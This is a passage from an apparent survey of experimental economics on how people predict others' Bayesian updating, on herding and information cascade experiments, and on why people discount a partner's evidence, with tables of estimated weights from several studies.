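When the priors differed, participants expected information to bring the others' beliefs closer to their own, as the theorem predicts. On average, they expected the source with 65 percent accuracy to close the gap by 12 percentage points and the source with 90 percent accuracy to close it by 17, only 5 points more. Detkova (2025) had reported on the same project in her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Experimental Economics*, and found no support for the predicted effect of accuracy.

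By the formula above, a source that is right 65 percent of the time should close the gap by at most about 5.4 points, whatever the two priors are. Participants expected more than twice that. So accuracy has a small effect on people's predictions partly because they expect too much of poor information, not only because they expect too little of good information.

A participant who ignored the source and guessed a number between her own prior and the strangers' would produce nearly the same results. She would predict no shift when the priors are the same, a shift towards her own prior when they differ, and no effect of accuracy. This doesn't explain the predictions of participants whose priors differed from the strangers' by more than 40 points. They expected the accurate source to change the strangers' belief more, by about 10 points at the median and almost 20 when their own prior was extreme.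 For priors of 0.8 and 0.2, Bayes' rule gives a difference of 28 points.

### Where the effect of accuracy goes

To predict Bob's average posterior, Anne needs his posterior after each possible signal and the chance of each signal. Agranov and Detkova look for the missing effect in each of these two components.

In the treatment where participants saw the stranger's signal, the researchers directly measured the posteriors that participants predicted for the stranger. They then fitted Grether's rule, in which both exponents are 1 for a Bayesian. The table compares the exponents for people's own updating with those for the updating they predicted in others.

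| Statements | Prior, own updating | Prior, predicted for others | Signal, own updating | Signal, predicted for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Neutral | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Political | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Participants predicted that others would respond to a signal about as strongly as they themselves did. The difference between 0.46 and 0.43 is well within the margin of error. But participants expected others to hold on to their priors much less firmly than people really do.

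People predict that others' beliefs will end up closer to 50 percent than they actually do, and actual posteriors are already closer to 50 percent than Bayes' rule implies. Suppose Bob starts at 90 percent and a source with 65 percent accuracy contradicts him. Under Bayes' rule, his belief falls to 83 percent. The exponents for all statements imply that people in his position actually fall to about 72 percent and that others expect them to fall to 60. Others therefore overestimate how much he changes his mind, so it would be misleading to say that people think others respond less to evidence. If the same source confirms Bob's view, the exponents imply an actual belief of 82 percent and a predicted belief of 72, both lower than his initial 90 percent.

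The low weight on the prior may have other explanations. Anne knows why she holds her own opinion, but she sees Bob's only as a number and may suspect that he was guessing. Her own view of rhino horn may also influence her prediction for him. It should not when she can see his signal, but the regression leaves out her view, so any such influence could look like neglect of Bob's prior.

Agranov and Detkova inferred the second component, how likely participants thought each signal was, from their other predictions, because asking directly might have prompted a calculation that participants would not otherwise have made. They took the posteriors that participants predicted when they saw the signal, weighted them in various ways, and checked which weights came closest to the predicted averages. Weights based on Anne's prior explain 43 percent of the variation, and weights based on Bob's prior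 explain 27 percent. They favour an equal mix of the two priors as a compromise, though it explains less (37 percent) than Anne's prior alone.

An equal mix would mean that Anne treats Bob's opinion as evidence. The theorem rules this out by assumption, but it is quite sensible, since a stranger who is 80 percent sure that a statement is false may know something she doesn't. The following table shows how each departure from the benchmark changes the example of Anne at 0.8 and Bob at 0.2. Its lower rows use the exponents that participants predicted for others (0.31 and 0.43).

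| Bob's posteriors | Anne's view of the signals | Average at 65% accuracy | Average at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | From her own prior | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Bayesian | From an equal mix of priors | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| As people predict them | From her own prior | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| As people predict them | From an equal mix of priors | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Either change cuts the effect of accuracy by at least half, and together they reduce it to less than 2 points. The predicted posteriors also explain why participants expected the weak source to change Bob's belief so much. If Bob forgets most of his prior whenever he hears any news, even poor information moves his belief far from 0.2.

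Agranov and Detkova reach a similar conclusion with a different version of the second component, in which Grether's rule distorts the signal frequencies too. They find that distorting the posteriors matters more than distorting the frequencies. With distorted posteriors alone, participants' answers rise by 9.6 points for every 10-point rise in the model's predictions. With distorted frequencies alone they rise by 7.3 points, and with neither distortion by 5.5. Even the best version's predictions differ from individual answers by 24 percentage points, so the model describes the average participant much better than it describes individuals.

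The results of the two treatments are also not fully consistent. The posteriors that participants predicted after seeing the signal imply that someone who starts at 90 percent should end up at about 71 percent on average. Participants with the same prior who predicted the average directly said 86 or 90 percent, depending on whether one uses the mean or the median line. People apparently do not work out an average by imagining each signal in turn. They may start from the prior and adjust it a little, which would also hide most of the effect of accuracy.

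These expectations matter in markets where sellers can choose to have their products tested. In a model by Kartik and colleagues, the seller who is just willing to take the test has a worse product than the others who take it, so she expects the result to lower buyers' opinion of her product. She expects a more accurate test to lower it further, so fewer sellers take the test when it is more accurate. If sellers, like participants in the experiment, expect others to react in much the same way to more and less accurate tests, improving a test should deter fewer sellers than the model predicts.

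### Politics and certainty

With political statements, participants made the opposite error about the prior. They predicted that others would give their priors a weight of 0.74, when the actual weight was 0.52. They also underestimated how much others would react to signals, and the accuracy of the signals made no difference to the average posteriors they predicted. People apparently overestimate how stubborn strangers are about politics, although a Bayesian would give the prior even more weight. Only three of the twelve statements were political, covering foreign aid, economic growth under Democratic and Republican presidents, and the share of Americans who are black. Since each had one fixed prior, the estimate of 0.74 rests on three prior values at most.

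Participants who said they were completely certain changed their beliefs more than Bayes' rule allows. Under the rule, someone who gives a statement a probability of 0 or 100 percent can never change her mind, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. In the experiment, people with such priors fell to an average of 63 percent (with a median of 80) after a signal that contradicted them, which is statistically indistinguishable from the response of people with priors of 90 to 99 percent. Others correctly predicted that strangers who were 100 percent sure would become less certain after seeing contrary evidence.

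Participants who reported a belief of 100 percent may have meant only that they were very sure. To test this, Agranov and Detkova offered them a choice between 10 dollars for certain and 11 dollars if their original belief was right. A person who cares only about expected winnings should take the bet only if she is at least 91 percent confident. About three quarters took it, including about 65 percent of those who had received a contradicting signal. Many of those who bet after a contradicting signal can't have believed the lower number they had just reported, unless they enjoyed the gamble or thought the choice unlikely to count, since only eight participants in each treatment were paid for it. Some people may respond to a signal by reporting the belief they think they ought to have, and they may expect others to do the same.

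### Thirty balls and three players

*Higher-order learning* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2021) tracked people's predictions about others as evidence accumulated. The main experiment had 249 students in Mexico City in 2017. A computer chose one of two urns, one with two-thirds orange balls and the other with two-thirds purple, and drew thirty balls with replacement. After every ball, Player 1 stated how likely the orange urn was, Player 2 predicted Player 1's answer, and Player 3 predicted Player 2's. All three saw the same balls in the public treatment, while each saw only her own draws in the private treatment. The players received no feedback about one another's answers.

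With public balls, three Bayesians who believe the others are also Bayesian would always give the same number. With private balls, each player's answer should be closer to 0.50 than the previous player's. After seeing a single orange ball, Player 1 should say 0.67. If Player 2 has seen an orange ball, she gives Player 1 a 5/9 chance of having seen one too, so she should predict 5/9 × 0.67 + 4/9 × 0.33 = 0.52. Player 3, after also seeing an orange ball, should reason the same way about Player 2 and say 0.50.

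Players 2 and 3 partly understood this. They put about 6.5 percentage points less on the correct urn when the balls were private, so they realised that others might have seen something different. But Player 3 was no more cautious than Player 2.

Players in the public treatment did not predict one another's answers well. Player 2 missed Player 1's actual answer by 28 points on average, and Player 3 missed Player 2's by 25. These errors went in both directions and cancelled out, so the three players' average answers were nearly identical. Predictions were no better with public balls than with private ones, even though players could see the others' evidence. Predictions also did not improve as more balls were drawn, and in the private treatment they became worse by about 11 points over the thirty draws.

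Evdokimov and Garfagnini ran online versions of the experiment in which each participant stated her own belief and predicted a partner's. The median gap between the two numbers was exactly zero for 62 percent of participants with public balls and 48 percent with private balls.

In the private version, a gap of zero is usually a mistake. A person whose own draws favour orange should expect her partner to be less convinced, since he hasn't seen them. People who make this mistake may be projecting their information, or imagining that others know what they know. Danz, Madarász and Wang, in *The Biases of Others*, found that people project their information in another kind of experiment. They also found that people expect others to project onto them, but underestimate how much others do so.

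In the public version, where both partners have the same evidence, a gap of zero suggests that people project their own way of updating onto their partner. It may also mean that they think a partner is as likely to overreact as to underreact, so their own belief is a fair guess at the average. Some may have typed the same number twice just to get through sixty questions, but few did so every time, since only 8 percent had an average gap of zero.

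### Why more evidence doesn't help

One might expect predictions to improve in the end even if everyone updates badly, because with enough balls everybody should become sure of the right urn. This fails if people neglect their priors. In Grether's rule, each new ball changes a person's belief as follows:

new log-odds = d × old log-odds + c × (log-odds of the latest ball)

An orange ball has log-odds of 0.69 and a purple ball −0.69, so the average ball from a mostly orange urn adds 0.23. If a person has d = 1, the sum grows without limit and she approaches certainty at a speed that depends on c. If d is below 1, she loses a share of her accumulated evidence with each new ball. Her belief stops rising when the loss equals the gain, at log-odds of 0.23c/(1 − d).

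With c = 1, that is a belief of about 0.91 if d = 0.9 and about 0.61 if d = 0.5. Two people with these values of d can watch the same balls for years and remain about 30 points apart. If each predicts that the other shares her belief, both predictions stay about 30 points off. People who differ only in c avoid this problem if they all have d = 1, because they all approach certainty, though at different speeds.

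Evdokimov and Garfagnini estimated both weights for every participant in the public treatment and found that they varied widely. When they simulated players with these weights over 300 balls, the predictions became less accurate at first and then levelled off. A Player 2 who knew the distribution of weights, but not her partner's own, would have been 19 percent more accurate than real participants. A Player 3 with the same knowledge would have been 25 percent more accurate, but neither player's predictions would have converged on the truth.

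A further online treatment with 154 people confirmed the forecast. Participants saw ten public balls in each period, 300 in all, and predicted their partners no better in the second half than in the first. Their own beliefs at the end were no closer to the truth than those of people who had seen only 30 balls. Showing the balls in batches of ten may have contributed to this, because Benjamin's survey found that people infer less from a sample when they see it all at once.

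These results bear on what Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson called common learning in a 2008 paper of that name. A group learns a fact in common when everyone becomes nearly certain of it, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain, and so on. Joint ventures may depend on this. If two firms will each invest only when confident that the other is confident too, both may learn that the project is good and still not invest. Cripps and his co-authors gave conditions on the signals under which Bayesians achieve common learning. It requires people to predict one another's beliefs with increasing accuracy, which the participants in Mexico City and online did not do.

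The theorem still holds, since it is about Bayesians, but the assumption that people apply Bayes' rule to their own evidence fails. People never become certain which urn it is, and in the simulation, correct beliefs about others' updating do not fix this. Feedback might help more. Participants in the experiment never learned what their partners had said, whereas business partners can usually tell each other what they think.

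### Do people project, or do they think less of others?

Agranov and Detkova interpret their results as people using their own updating as a model for others', while expecting others to depart further from Bayes' rule. But average predictions can't establish this kind of projection. Participants and strangers came from the same pool of Prolific users, so the average participant should update much as the average stranger does. Participants who assumed that strangers update as they do would therefore give the same answers, on average, as participants who had correctly observed how strangers update. Distinguishing the two requires testing whether people who update differently from the average expect others to update as they do.

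A later experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2026), in *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, makes this possible. Participants again saw public balls, stated their own beliefs and predicted a partner's, but they also took a test of seven reasoning puzzles. Those with higher scores reacted more strongly to each ball, with the estimated weight on a signal rising from 0.07 for someone who solved no puzzles to about 0.42 for someone who solved all seven. High scorers should have expected a typical partner to be more cautious if they understood that they were unusual, but they predicted that the partner's belief would exactly match their own about half the time, compared with 29 percent of the time for low scorers. This points to projection, as does the finding that participants on average underestimated how much they and their partners disagreed.

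The same data give some support to the view that people think others respond less. Evdokimov and Garfagnini sorted all predictions by how they compared with the participant's own belief, leaving out cases where she was at exactly 50:50:

| Prediction of the partner's belief | Share |
|---|---|
| The same as her own | 39% |
| Same urn, but less sure | 30% |
| The other urn | 15% |
| Same urn, and more sure | 16% |

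Among people who did not repeat their own number, nearly three predicted a weaker belief in their favoured urn for every one who predicted a stronger belief. Some of this imbalance must come from random answers, since a person who is 80 percent sure and types a random number for her partner will land below 80 far more often than above it. But random answers can't explain all of it, because about nine in ten participants gave the same type of answer in at least a third of the periods.

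People's predictions also depend on what they know about their partner. When participants learned that their partner had scored in the bottom half of the test, the share who attributed their own belief to him fell from 44 to 29 percent. Learning that he had scored in the top half hardly changed the share. People therefore seem to start by assuming that others believe what they do, and to revise that assumption mainly when they have a reason to doubt the other person's ability.

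Projection makes it harder to tell whether people believe that others follow Bayes' rule. Participants predicted weights of 0.31 and 0.43 for others, far from the Bayesian value of 1. Taken literally, these predictions refute rung B. But a person who under-infers usually doesn't know that she does. If she thinks her own answer is correct and expects everyone else to reach it too, her predictions will repeat her own error even though she believes that others reason correctly.

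### Same prediction, lower price

If people only projected their own beliefs onto others, they should value another person's judgement as highly as their own. *Do Others Believe the Same?* (2023), an unfinished study by Dario Trujano-Ochoa, compares predictions and prices in one experiment. Participants stated their posteriors for draws of coloured chips and predicted those of another participant. They also named the most they would pay for a signal if a rule based on their own stated beliefs turned it into a decision, and the most they would pay if the rule were based on the other participant's beliefs.

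On average, participants expected others to reach the same posteriors as they did, whether or not they had started from the same prior. Yet they offered less when the decision would follow the other person's rule. Çelen and colleagues found a similar discount for other people's guesses, but here there is evidence that participants did not expect others to be more cautious on average.

Agranov and Detkova suggest that the price may nonetheless be lower because people expect others to update more conservatively. That is hard to reconcile with the predictions, unless politeness or lack of effort kept people from stating what they really thought. Trujano-Ochoa, in *Biased Beliefs with Heterogeneous Priors* (2023), connects the result with research on decision rights, which suggests instead that people may like to be in charge and so pay less for information that someone else will use, however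 well that person reasons.

The two findings could also be reconciled without any taste for control if people expect a partner's beliefs to vary. A partner whose belief is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.95 has the same average belief as one who always says 0.70, but he would choose the wrong urn half the time. Anne could therefore expect Bob to agree with her on average and still reasonably pay less for his decisions. None of these experiments can test this idea, because they asked participants for a single number. Evdokimov and Garfagnini point out that two people can predict the same average while one of them is far less certain about it, and they leave measuring the whole range of beliefs that people think others might hold to later research.

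## What do herding experiments reveal about trust in others' judgement?

Anyone who joins a crowd against her own evidence must think the crowd's guesses contain some information. Herding experiments therefore give some idea of what people think of others' judgement without asking them for prices or predictions, and they have produced tens of thousands of choices. In most of these experiments, people follow others less often than they should, but it is harder to tell whether this is because they distrust others' reasoning.

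### The laboratory game

Anderson and Holt ran the first cascade experiment in 1997. Six participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each saw one ball, which indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time. They also knew all the earlier guesses and earned money for a right answer. As in Ada's line, a cascade should begin if the first two guesses match.

Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses allowed one. But in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues found that participants whose privately drawn ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people who join cascades do so for Bayesian reasons, and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained choices much better than Bayes'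 rule did. Both rules predict the same choice when a participant goes first or when her ball matches the crowd, so only cases where ball and crowd conflict can distinguish them.

Even those cases don't show why someone follows her own ball. Suppose Cleo, third in line, holds a white ball after Ada and Ben have both guessed urn 1, and she guesses urn 2. She may doubt that the other two followed their balls. Or she may trust them completely but give her own ball more weight than their two combined. She may also have clicked on the wrong urn, or want to show Dan what colour she drew.

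### Two to one against

Judging whether people follow others too little requires knowing when following them is the better choice. This can be derived from theory only if all participants are perfect Bayesians, and real participants make mistakes. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) instead estimates it from the pooled data of 13 experiments. The method groups cases in which participants in the same treatment saw the same earlier guesses and drew the same colour, then counts how often the correct urn was the one their own ball made less likely. If that urn was correct in 60 of 100 cases, guessing against the ball had a payoff of 0.60.

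This requires no theory of how anyone thinks. Economists say that people have rational expectations when their beliefs about others' behaviour are correct on average. Such people should contradict their ball whenever the payoff of doing so exceeds one half. Some will make mistakes, but as long as the mistakes are random, more than half of them should still make the better choice. A graph of how often people contradict their ball against the payoff of doing so should therefore pass through the point where both equal one half.

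In Weizsäcker's data, half the participants contradicted their ball only when the payoff from doing so reached 0.68, or odds of about 2:1 against the ball. When contradicting it was the better choice, participants did so 44 percent of the time. An earlier version, Weizsäcker (2008), reported that participants in these situations earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs, hardly more than random guessing would have earned.

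A ball that is right two-thirds of the time favours one answer by 2:1. If the overall odds are still 2:1 against that answer, the other participants' guesses alone must favour the opposite answer by 4:1. A participant who is undecided at that point is treating those guesses as if they favoured it by only 2:1, which just cancels her own ball. On the log-odds scale, she is either giving the guesses half their proper weight or counting her own ball twice. Justified doubt about other people can't explain this, because the payoff from following them already reflects every mistake they actually made.

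Participants did better when everyone before them had agreed. According to Weizsäcker's web appendix, people late in a unanimous sequence were fairly willing to guess against the ball they had drawn when it conflicted with the earlier guesses. People who saw mixed guesses and should have guessed against their own ball did so much less often.

### How much of the result survives

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) point out a flaw in the payoff estimates in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment that reuses the original paper's title and appeared in the same journal in 2013. Many situations occurred only a few times. If the computer picked urn 2 in seven of the ten rounds that led to some situation, the estimated payoff of guessing urn 2 there is 0.70, even if the true chance was 0.50. Participants could not have known that urn 2 had been picked unusually often, but they did know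 the true odds of each urn and the true accuracy of the balls, because the experimenters had told them.

In four of the experimental treatments, the estimates even implied that the first person in line should bet against her own ball, which is never right. To find out how much such noise matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who make random errors but know exactly how often others err. By construction, these players' choices cross the halfway mark at a true payoff of 0.5. When they applied Weizsäcker's method to the simulated choices, the crossing came at about 0.56 for careful players and 0.66 for very erratic ones, so the method can indicate a bias in people who have none.

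Weizsäcker was aware of measurement error and repeated the analysis with only the more common situations. For situations that occurred more than a hundred times, the straight line in the web appendix crosses one half at a payoff of about 0.66, so rare situations alone don't produce the result.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then recalculated the payoffs for 30,683 decisions, nearly all from the same experiments. They used the true odds of each urn and the true accuracy of a drawn ball as a clue to the urn, and took only people's choices from the data.

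| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff at which half of participants contradict their ball | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The same payoff as odds | 2.1:1 | 1.6:1 |
| How often people contradicted their ball when they should have | 44% | 60% |

The bias is smaller but remains, and the data still reject rational expectations. With balls of accuracy two-thirds, a crossing at 0.61 means that people count their own ball as about 1.6 balls instead of two. The comment also gives a different explanation for why people do better in unanimous lines, namely because a unanimous history is stronger evidence, not because it is easier to interpret.

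Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call participants "moderately successful in learning from others", since those who should have contradicted their ball earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned. This measure is lenient, because if the best choice is right 65 percent of the time, a person who tosses a coin earns 77 percent of the maximum. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer provide better evidence that the bias may be small. In a single experiment, they collected almost 20,000 decisions, enough to measure payoffs precisely, and found almost no tendency to favour one's own ball.

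### Estimating beliefs from mistakes

Weizsäcker's method can show that people give others' guesses too little weight, but not what they believe about others. To infer those beliefs, researchers fit models that estimate a person's own errors separately from the errors she expects others to make.

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, changed the game so that participants had to pay a small price to see a ball. Among Bayesians who trust each other, only the first person buys. The second can copy her guess, which is as good as a ball, and a ball of his own could at most produce a tie. But his own ball becomes valuable if he doubts that she followed hers. If he thinks she follows her ball 90 percent of the time, he expects to be right 63 percent of the time by copying her and 67 percent by buying a ball and following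 it.

Participants bought too many balls. Kübler and Weizsäcker explained this with a model that has a separate error rate for each level of reasoning. For example, Cleo has her own error rate, a rate she attributes to Ben, and a rate she thinks Ben attributes to Ada. The model's estimates showed that participants used only short chains of reasoning, which became significantly noisier at each higher level. In terms of the ladder of assumptions, participants doubted that others respond properly to their evidence, and had even less idea how others interpret the choices of the people before them.

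The purchases alone are weaker evidence of distrust than they seem, because people may just buy too much of whatever is for sale. Duffy and colleagues mention a later experiment by Çelen and Hyndman in which the balls were free and participants had to pay to see other people's choices. Those participants bought too much social information.

At two universities in California, Goeree and colleagues kept the balls free but lengthened the lines from six people to 20 or 40. A ball pointed to the right urn with probability five-ninths or two-thirds. In theory nearly every line should have ended in an unbroken cascade, but only 17 of the 206 lines of 20 people did, and 8 of the 116 lines of 40. People who broke a cascade held a ball that pointed to the other urn 84 percent of the time, so a break was informative to everyone who came later. After a cascade on the wrong urn broke, one on the right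 urn followed in more than 21 percent of cases, while the reverse happened in less than 6 percent.

Their model, called quantal response equilibrium, assumes that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If a person believes in urn 1 with probability π, then

chance of guessing urn 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π)))

A participant with λ (lambda) = 0 picks an urn at random, and one with a large λ nearly always picks the urn she thinks more likely. In the basic model, everyone knows everyone else's λ. Goeree and colleagues also tested two extensions, one in which people may be wrong about others' λ and one in which they may treat the one ball they drew as if it were α (alpha) balls. The table gives the estimates from the 2004 version of the paper. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

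| What the model allows | λ in own choices | λ expected of others | Weight on own ball (α) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 6.12 | 6.12 | 1 | −3,650 |
| Wrong beliefs about others' errors | 6.32 | 4.48 | 1 | −3,636 |
| Overweighted own ball | 4.23 | 4.23 | 2.46 | −3,466 |
| Both | 4.09 | 4.92 | 2.59 | −3,462 |

The estimates in the second row suggest distrust, but they barely improve the fit. They imply that when a ball is right two-thirds of the time, the first person in line follows it 89 percent of the time, but others expect her to do so only 82 percent of the time. Allowing for people overweighting their own ball improves the fit far more and reverses the distrust, so that people expect others to be slightly more accurate than they are themselves. Goeree and colleagues conclude that beliefs about others' errors are approximately right. The published version,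 *Self-correcting information cascades* (2007), also finds strong evidence that people overweight private information.

People don't generally overrate a ball as such. When they see one ball and nothing else, they usually infer too little from it or about the right amount, as Benjamin's survey showed. A ball seems to count for two and a half only when they weigh it against other people's guesses. So α may measure how little weight people give those guesses, and some of that underweighting could still be distrust of a kind that a single λ doesn't describe.

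Another of their models, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think, supports this suspicion. People at level 0 guess at random, those at level 1 believe everyone else is at level 0, and those at higher levels believe everyone else is at some lower level. When Goeree and colleagues added these levels to the model with an overweighted ball, the log-likelihood improved to −3,411 and α fell to 1.81. The average level was 2.9, which implies that about 6 percent of people guess at random but 16 percent think everybody else does. In the best-fitting model, therefore, some participants distrust others considerably more than is justified.

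### Asking people what they believe

A stated probability carries more information than a guess. Asking for one before and after a person sees her own signal separates the weight she gives to others from the weight she gives to that signal. De Filippis, Guarino and their co-authors did this in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, using signals that were 70 percent accurate. They measured every response as a number of signals, so that a Bayesian has a weight of 1. People overweighted their own signal only when it contradicted what they already believed.

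People who saw only their own signal gave it a median weight of exactly 1. Those who saw only a predecessor's stated probability gave it a median weight of 0.94, though a quarter of them gave it 0.13 or less. Predecessors moved in the wrong direction in only 3.5 percent of cases, so their statements were nearly as good as the signals behind them.

Participants gave more weight to a predecessor's statement when it was more confident. The median weight was 1.31 for statements above 83 percent, but only 0.48 for those between 50 and 67 percent. Participants apparently took cautious statements as weak evidence. This was a mistake, because a predecessor who says 60 percent has almost certainly seen the same signal as one who says 70 percent, and has only drawn too weak a conclusion from it.

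The second participant then saw a signal of his own and stated a probability again. The median weight given to this signal was 0.96 if it agreed with his first statement and 1.70 if it didn't. Suppose Ben says 70 percent after hearing Ada, and then draws an equally strong signal that points the other way. Bayes' rule would bring him to 50 percent, but a weight of 1.70 brings him to 36 percent.

No level of distrust can make this asymmetry Bayesian. If Ben doubts Ada, his doubt should already have lowered his first answer. His own signal is independent of hers, so it should then change his odds by the same factor whichever way it points. The asymmetry also isn't a general habit of overreacting to conflicting news. When 36 other participants saw two signals themselves, with nobody else involved, the median weight on the second signal was 1.00 if it contradicted the first and 1.30 if it agreed.

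De Filippis and her co-authors propose that Ben has several theories of how reliable Ada is and uses whichever fits the evidence best. While he has only her statement, he assumes that she is reliable. When his own signal contradicts her, he switches to the theory that she misread hers, and then uses his signal a second time, as evidence about the good. A Bayesian would also consider Ada a little less reliable after a conflicting signal, but Bayes' rule already accounts for that change.

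One herding experiment tested trust in others' judgement directly by asking 56 people for the probability that their predecessor had seen a good signal. A Bayesian who knows that predecessors err 3.5 percent of the time should put this probability at 96.5 percent after a high statement, and lower it only to about 95 percent after receiving a contrary signal. Participants lowered it substantially. This is the clearest evidence from any herding experiment that people doubt others' reasoning and act on those doubts, though the doubts appear mostly when someone disagrees with them.

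In longer lines, an error called redundancy neglect works in the opposite direction to distrust. A participant who sees several stated probabilities may forget that the later ones already incorporate the earlier ones, and so count the first signal several times. In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (2021), Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues compared this error with overconfidence, in which each person gives her own signal more weight than other people's. Early signals have too much influence on later statements under redundancy neglect and too little under overconfidence. The participants' statements fitted overconfidence. As with α, however, it can be hard to tell whether a person overrates her own signal or underrates everyone else's.

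### Following one's own ball for the benefit of others

People may follow their own ball against the crowd without distrusting others' judgement, if they care about later participants. Someone who joins a cascade reveals nothing about her own ball to those who choose after her, which is Banerjee's herd externality. If she wants them to earn more, she may follow her ball to pass on what she knows, even though she trusts the crowd and expects to earn less by doing so.

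March and Ziegelmeyer tested this idea in *Altruistic Observational Learning* (2020). They ran two lines of participants in parallel, and later participants could see the guesses from only one line. People whose guesses were visible guessed against their own ball less often than those whose guesses were hidden, although both groups' earnings depended on the same evidence.

Duffy and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiment in Edinburgh, where each of 128 participants chose between seeing a ball and seeing the earlier guesses. The second person in a group of four has two successors, unlike the second person in a pair, who has none. The same people chose the ball 72 percent of the time in pairs and 83 percent in groups. Duffy and colleagues suggest altruism as one explanation, but also that people may think differently about a larger group.

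Altruism explains why Cleo might ignore a crowd that she trusts, but not why people who had to guess a predecessor's signal lost faith in the predecessor after receiving a conflicting signal of their own. People in that treatment had no successors to help.

### When people choose the crowd over a ball

In the same Edinburgh experiment, many participants relied on others too much, which seems to contradict most of the other results. Each ball indicated the correct answer with a probability of two-thirds. If everyone follows the information they choose, the second and third people in line gain nothing by looking at earlier guesses instead of a ball. The third person sees two guesses, but these disagree 44 percent of the time and are then uninformative, so on average they are no better than one ball. If the others might make mistakes, the ball is strictly better. Only the fourth person should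 look at the guesses, and only if the others rarely make mistakes.

| Position in the group of four | Chose to see earlier guesses |
|---|---|
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 59% |
| Fourth | 84% |

The first person in line went against her ball 8 percent of the time, so following the earlier guesses gave the third person a 64 percent chance of being right, compared with 67 percent for following a ball. Even the fourth would have done very slightly better with a ball (66.7 against 66.2 percent). Duffy and colleagues call the failure to allow for others' mistakes "non-compliance neglect". Çelen and colleagues inferred the opposite from prices, as did Kübler and Weizsäcker from purchases.

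Duffy and colleagues also argue that the bias towards private information usually found in these experiments is an artefact of their design. Following the crowd is the best choice in most positions of a standard cascade game, so nearly every mistake looks like stubbornness, whereas in their game a ball was always the better choice, so every mistake looked like conformity. This is a good objection to measuring the bias by counting mistakes, but it doesn't explain the crossing at 0.61, because someone with correct beliefs who errs at random still chooses the better urn more than half the time, whichever urn that is.

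The fourth person's choice is weak evidence about trust, because the two options were almost equally good. The second person's choice is more informative, because it was between one guess and one ball, and most participants preferred the ball. This agrees with the prices in Xiamen. Most participants chose the guesses once they could see two of them, which they would also do if they merely counted pieces of information without considering how others had reached their guesses. In an experiment by Goeree and Yariv that Duffy and colleagues describe, participants could choose between an informative ball and the guesses of people who had not seen one. About a third of the choices were for the guesses, which contained no useful information.

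## Is it others' reasoning that people discount, or any information that is not their own?

Ada's guess differs from a ball of Ben's own in two ways. Ada had to interpret her ball before Ben could learn from it, and the ball was hers. If Ben gives her guess too little weight, he may distrust her reasoning, or he may give less weight to any evidence that somebody else found (an ownership discount). Showing Ben her ball instead of her guess would distinguish these explanations. If he only distrusts her reasoning, he should treat her ball like his own.

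### Watching a partner draw

Conlon et al. ran three experiments comparing how people use their own draws with how they use a partner's. An urn held 20 balls, and every number of red ones from 4 to 16 was equally likely. Participants guessed the number of red balls after two sets of one, five or nine draws. In some rounds they drew both sets themselves, and in others a partner drew one set from the same urn. In the first two experiments, a perfect guess paid 105 rupees, less 15 for each ball of error, and participants typically earned about 350 rupees a day.

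The main measure is how much a guess rises for each red ball drawn beyond the number of white balls. The guess of a Bayesian who maximises expected earnings would rise by about 0.72 on average.

The first experiment had 500 participants in Chennai in 2019. When participants drew both sets themselves, their guess rose by 0.52 for each extra red ball in the second set. When a partner had drawn the second set and the two could discuss it face to face, the guess rose by only 0.24, or 54 percent less. Partners shared the payment for one randomly chosen guess, so neither gained by hiding or misreporting their draws. To check whether the conversation explained the gap, the experimenter in another round told each participant directly what the partner had drawn. Participants then responded even less to the partner's draws, 87 percent less than to their own.

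The second experiment had 292 participants in Chennai. In one round, partners sat side by side and watched each other draw, but they still responded 41 percent less to their partner's balls than to their own. The third experiment had 4,489 participants in Britain and the United States, divided among several online versions. In one version, participants clicked on a virtual urn to draw their own balls and read a summary of their partner's, and they responded 17 percent less to the partner's.

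| How participants learned the partner's draws | Response to own draws | Response to partner's draws | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chennai, first experiment: discussion | 0.52 | 0.24 | 54% |
| Chennai, first experiment: experimenter's report | 0.52 | 0.07 | 87% |
| Chennai, first experiment: report, then discussion | 0.52 | 0.28 | 46% |
| Chennai, second experiment: experimenter's report | 0.59 | 0.25 | 58% |
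| Chennai, second experiment: watching | 0.63 | 0.37 | 41% |
| Online: summary on screen | 0.52 | 0.43 | 17% |
| Online: watching an animation | 0.53 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Online: watching, with own draws also automatic | 0.48 | 0.46 | 4% |

The direction is the same throughout, but the size is uncertain. The shortfall with the experimenter's report was 87 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in the next, though both drew people from the same city. The estimate for watching is even less precise. The gap is 0.26 with a standard error of 0.13, so the true gap could be close to zero or about twice as large. Covid stopped that experiment well short of its planned 800 participants. The online gaps are smaller, but the first two of them are much more firmly established (p < 0.01).

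### Which explanations does this exclude?

A partner who only draws balls has no chance to misjudge them, so distrust of the partner's reasoning can't explain the result. Participants who watch the draws also have little reason to doubt the partner's honesty or memory, or to distrust the experimenter.

The order of the evidence doesn't explain the discount either. Participants in Chennai who learned the partner's draws first still responded to them 53 percent less than to their own, and the online experiment randomised the order. Some online participants saw only the partner's draws before making a first guess. They responded 17 percent less than those who had seen only their own draws, so the discount occurs even when participants have not yet seen any draws of their own.

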